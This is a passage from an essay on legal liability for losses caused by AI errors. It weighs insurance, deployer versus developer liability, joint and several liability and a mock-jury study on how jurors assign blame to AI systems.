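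In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from underperforming AI systems. The policy pays only if a system performs worse than the insurer expected when it assessed the system. Like a warranty of 98 percent accuracy, such a policy may not cover an isolated false answer from a system whose overall performance has not declined.

### One company or both

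Holding the deployer liable is simplest for users, who know which company they dealt with. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that liability can fall on the nearest human operator even if that person had little control, which it calls a "moral crumple zone". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor who approves an AI system's last step and faces liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. A large airline has little reason to object to being held liable, since it chose to replace its staff with a chatbot and can demand better terms from suppliers, but a dentist who bought a ready-made booking assistant has more.

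Putting the duty mainly on developers, as the AI LEAD Act would in the United States, has the opposite weakness. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) say in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that safety rules for developers alone may give a "free pass" to companies that put a model to risky uses.

Their mathematical model also shows how rules for deployers alone can fail. In it, a developer first decides how much to invest in safety, and a specialist company then adapts the product. If the law sets a weak safety standard for the specialist only, the developer can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. In one illustration with three specialists, two of the final products were less safe than with no regulation. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialist avoided this problem.

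The model is about minimum standards, not damages, and its numbers are invented, but the incentive it describes is realistic. A developer that never pays for users' losses has a reason to leave accuracy to its customers, unless those customers can recognise a better AI model and will pay more for it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues from accident economics that any party that can reduce the harm will invest too little in precautions if it faces no liability. Still, not every party should pay for every accident. In the 10 percent case, the developer should be open to a negligence claim but should defeat it if it shows that the deployers' checks were the better precaution.

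*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2007) shows that when either party could prevent an accident, placing all the liability on one of them is not always best. Some legal economists favor that rule because it makes clear who has to act. The paper also shows why a case-by-case search for the cheapest cost avoider can fail. If two bystanders on opposite banks of a river see someone drowning, and neither knows who could make the rescue more easily, each may leave it to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer to fine anyone who fails to take the required care, whether or not an accident follows, though they assume an ideal regulator. A developer and a deployer are better placed than the bystanders because they can agree in advance who will check what. Public rules are more useful when the deployer can only accept standard terms.

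If the loss is divided by fault, the user may recover only part of it when one company is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full amount from either responsible company, which can then seek a contribution from the other. However, a developer with 1 percent of the fault might pay almost the whole loss, and it might respond by refusing to supply small businesses.

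*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how juries might divide fault. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, including one about an AI-written weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and about 36 percent gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division. Some of the system's blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on the measure.

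A jury that blames the machine might therefore reduce a victim's compensation because it cannot assign fault to the machine itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would help a victim when the jury shifts blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when it blames the victim, whose share of fault still reduces the award. A judge could reduce that problem by telling jurors at the start that they must assign fault only to people and companies.

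Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer mostly to contract, because they expect both to be corporations able to negotiate. This is reasonable for a bank that can bargain over every clause, but if a tax start-up accepts a developer's standard terms, those terms may limit its claim against the developer to a year's fees. If a legislature gives deployers a right to recover from a careless developer, it should also decide whether standard terms can remove that right.
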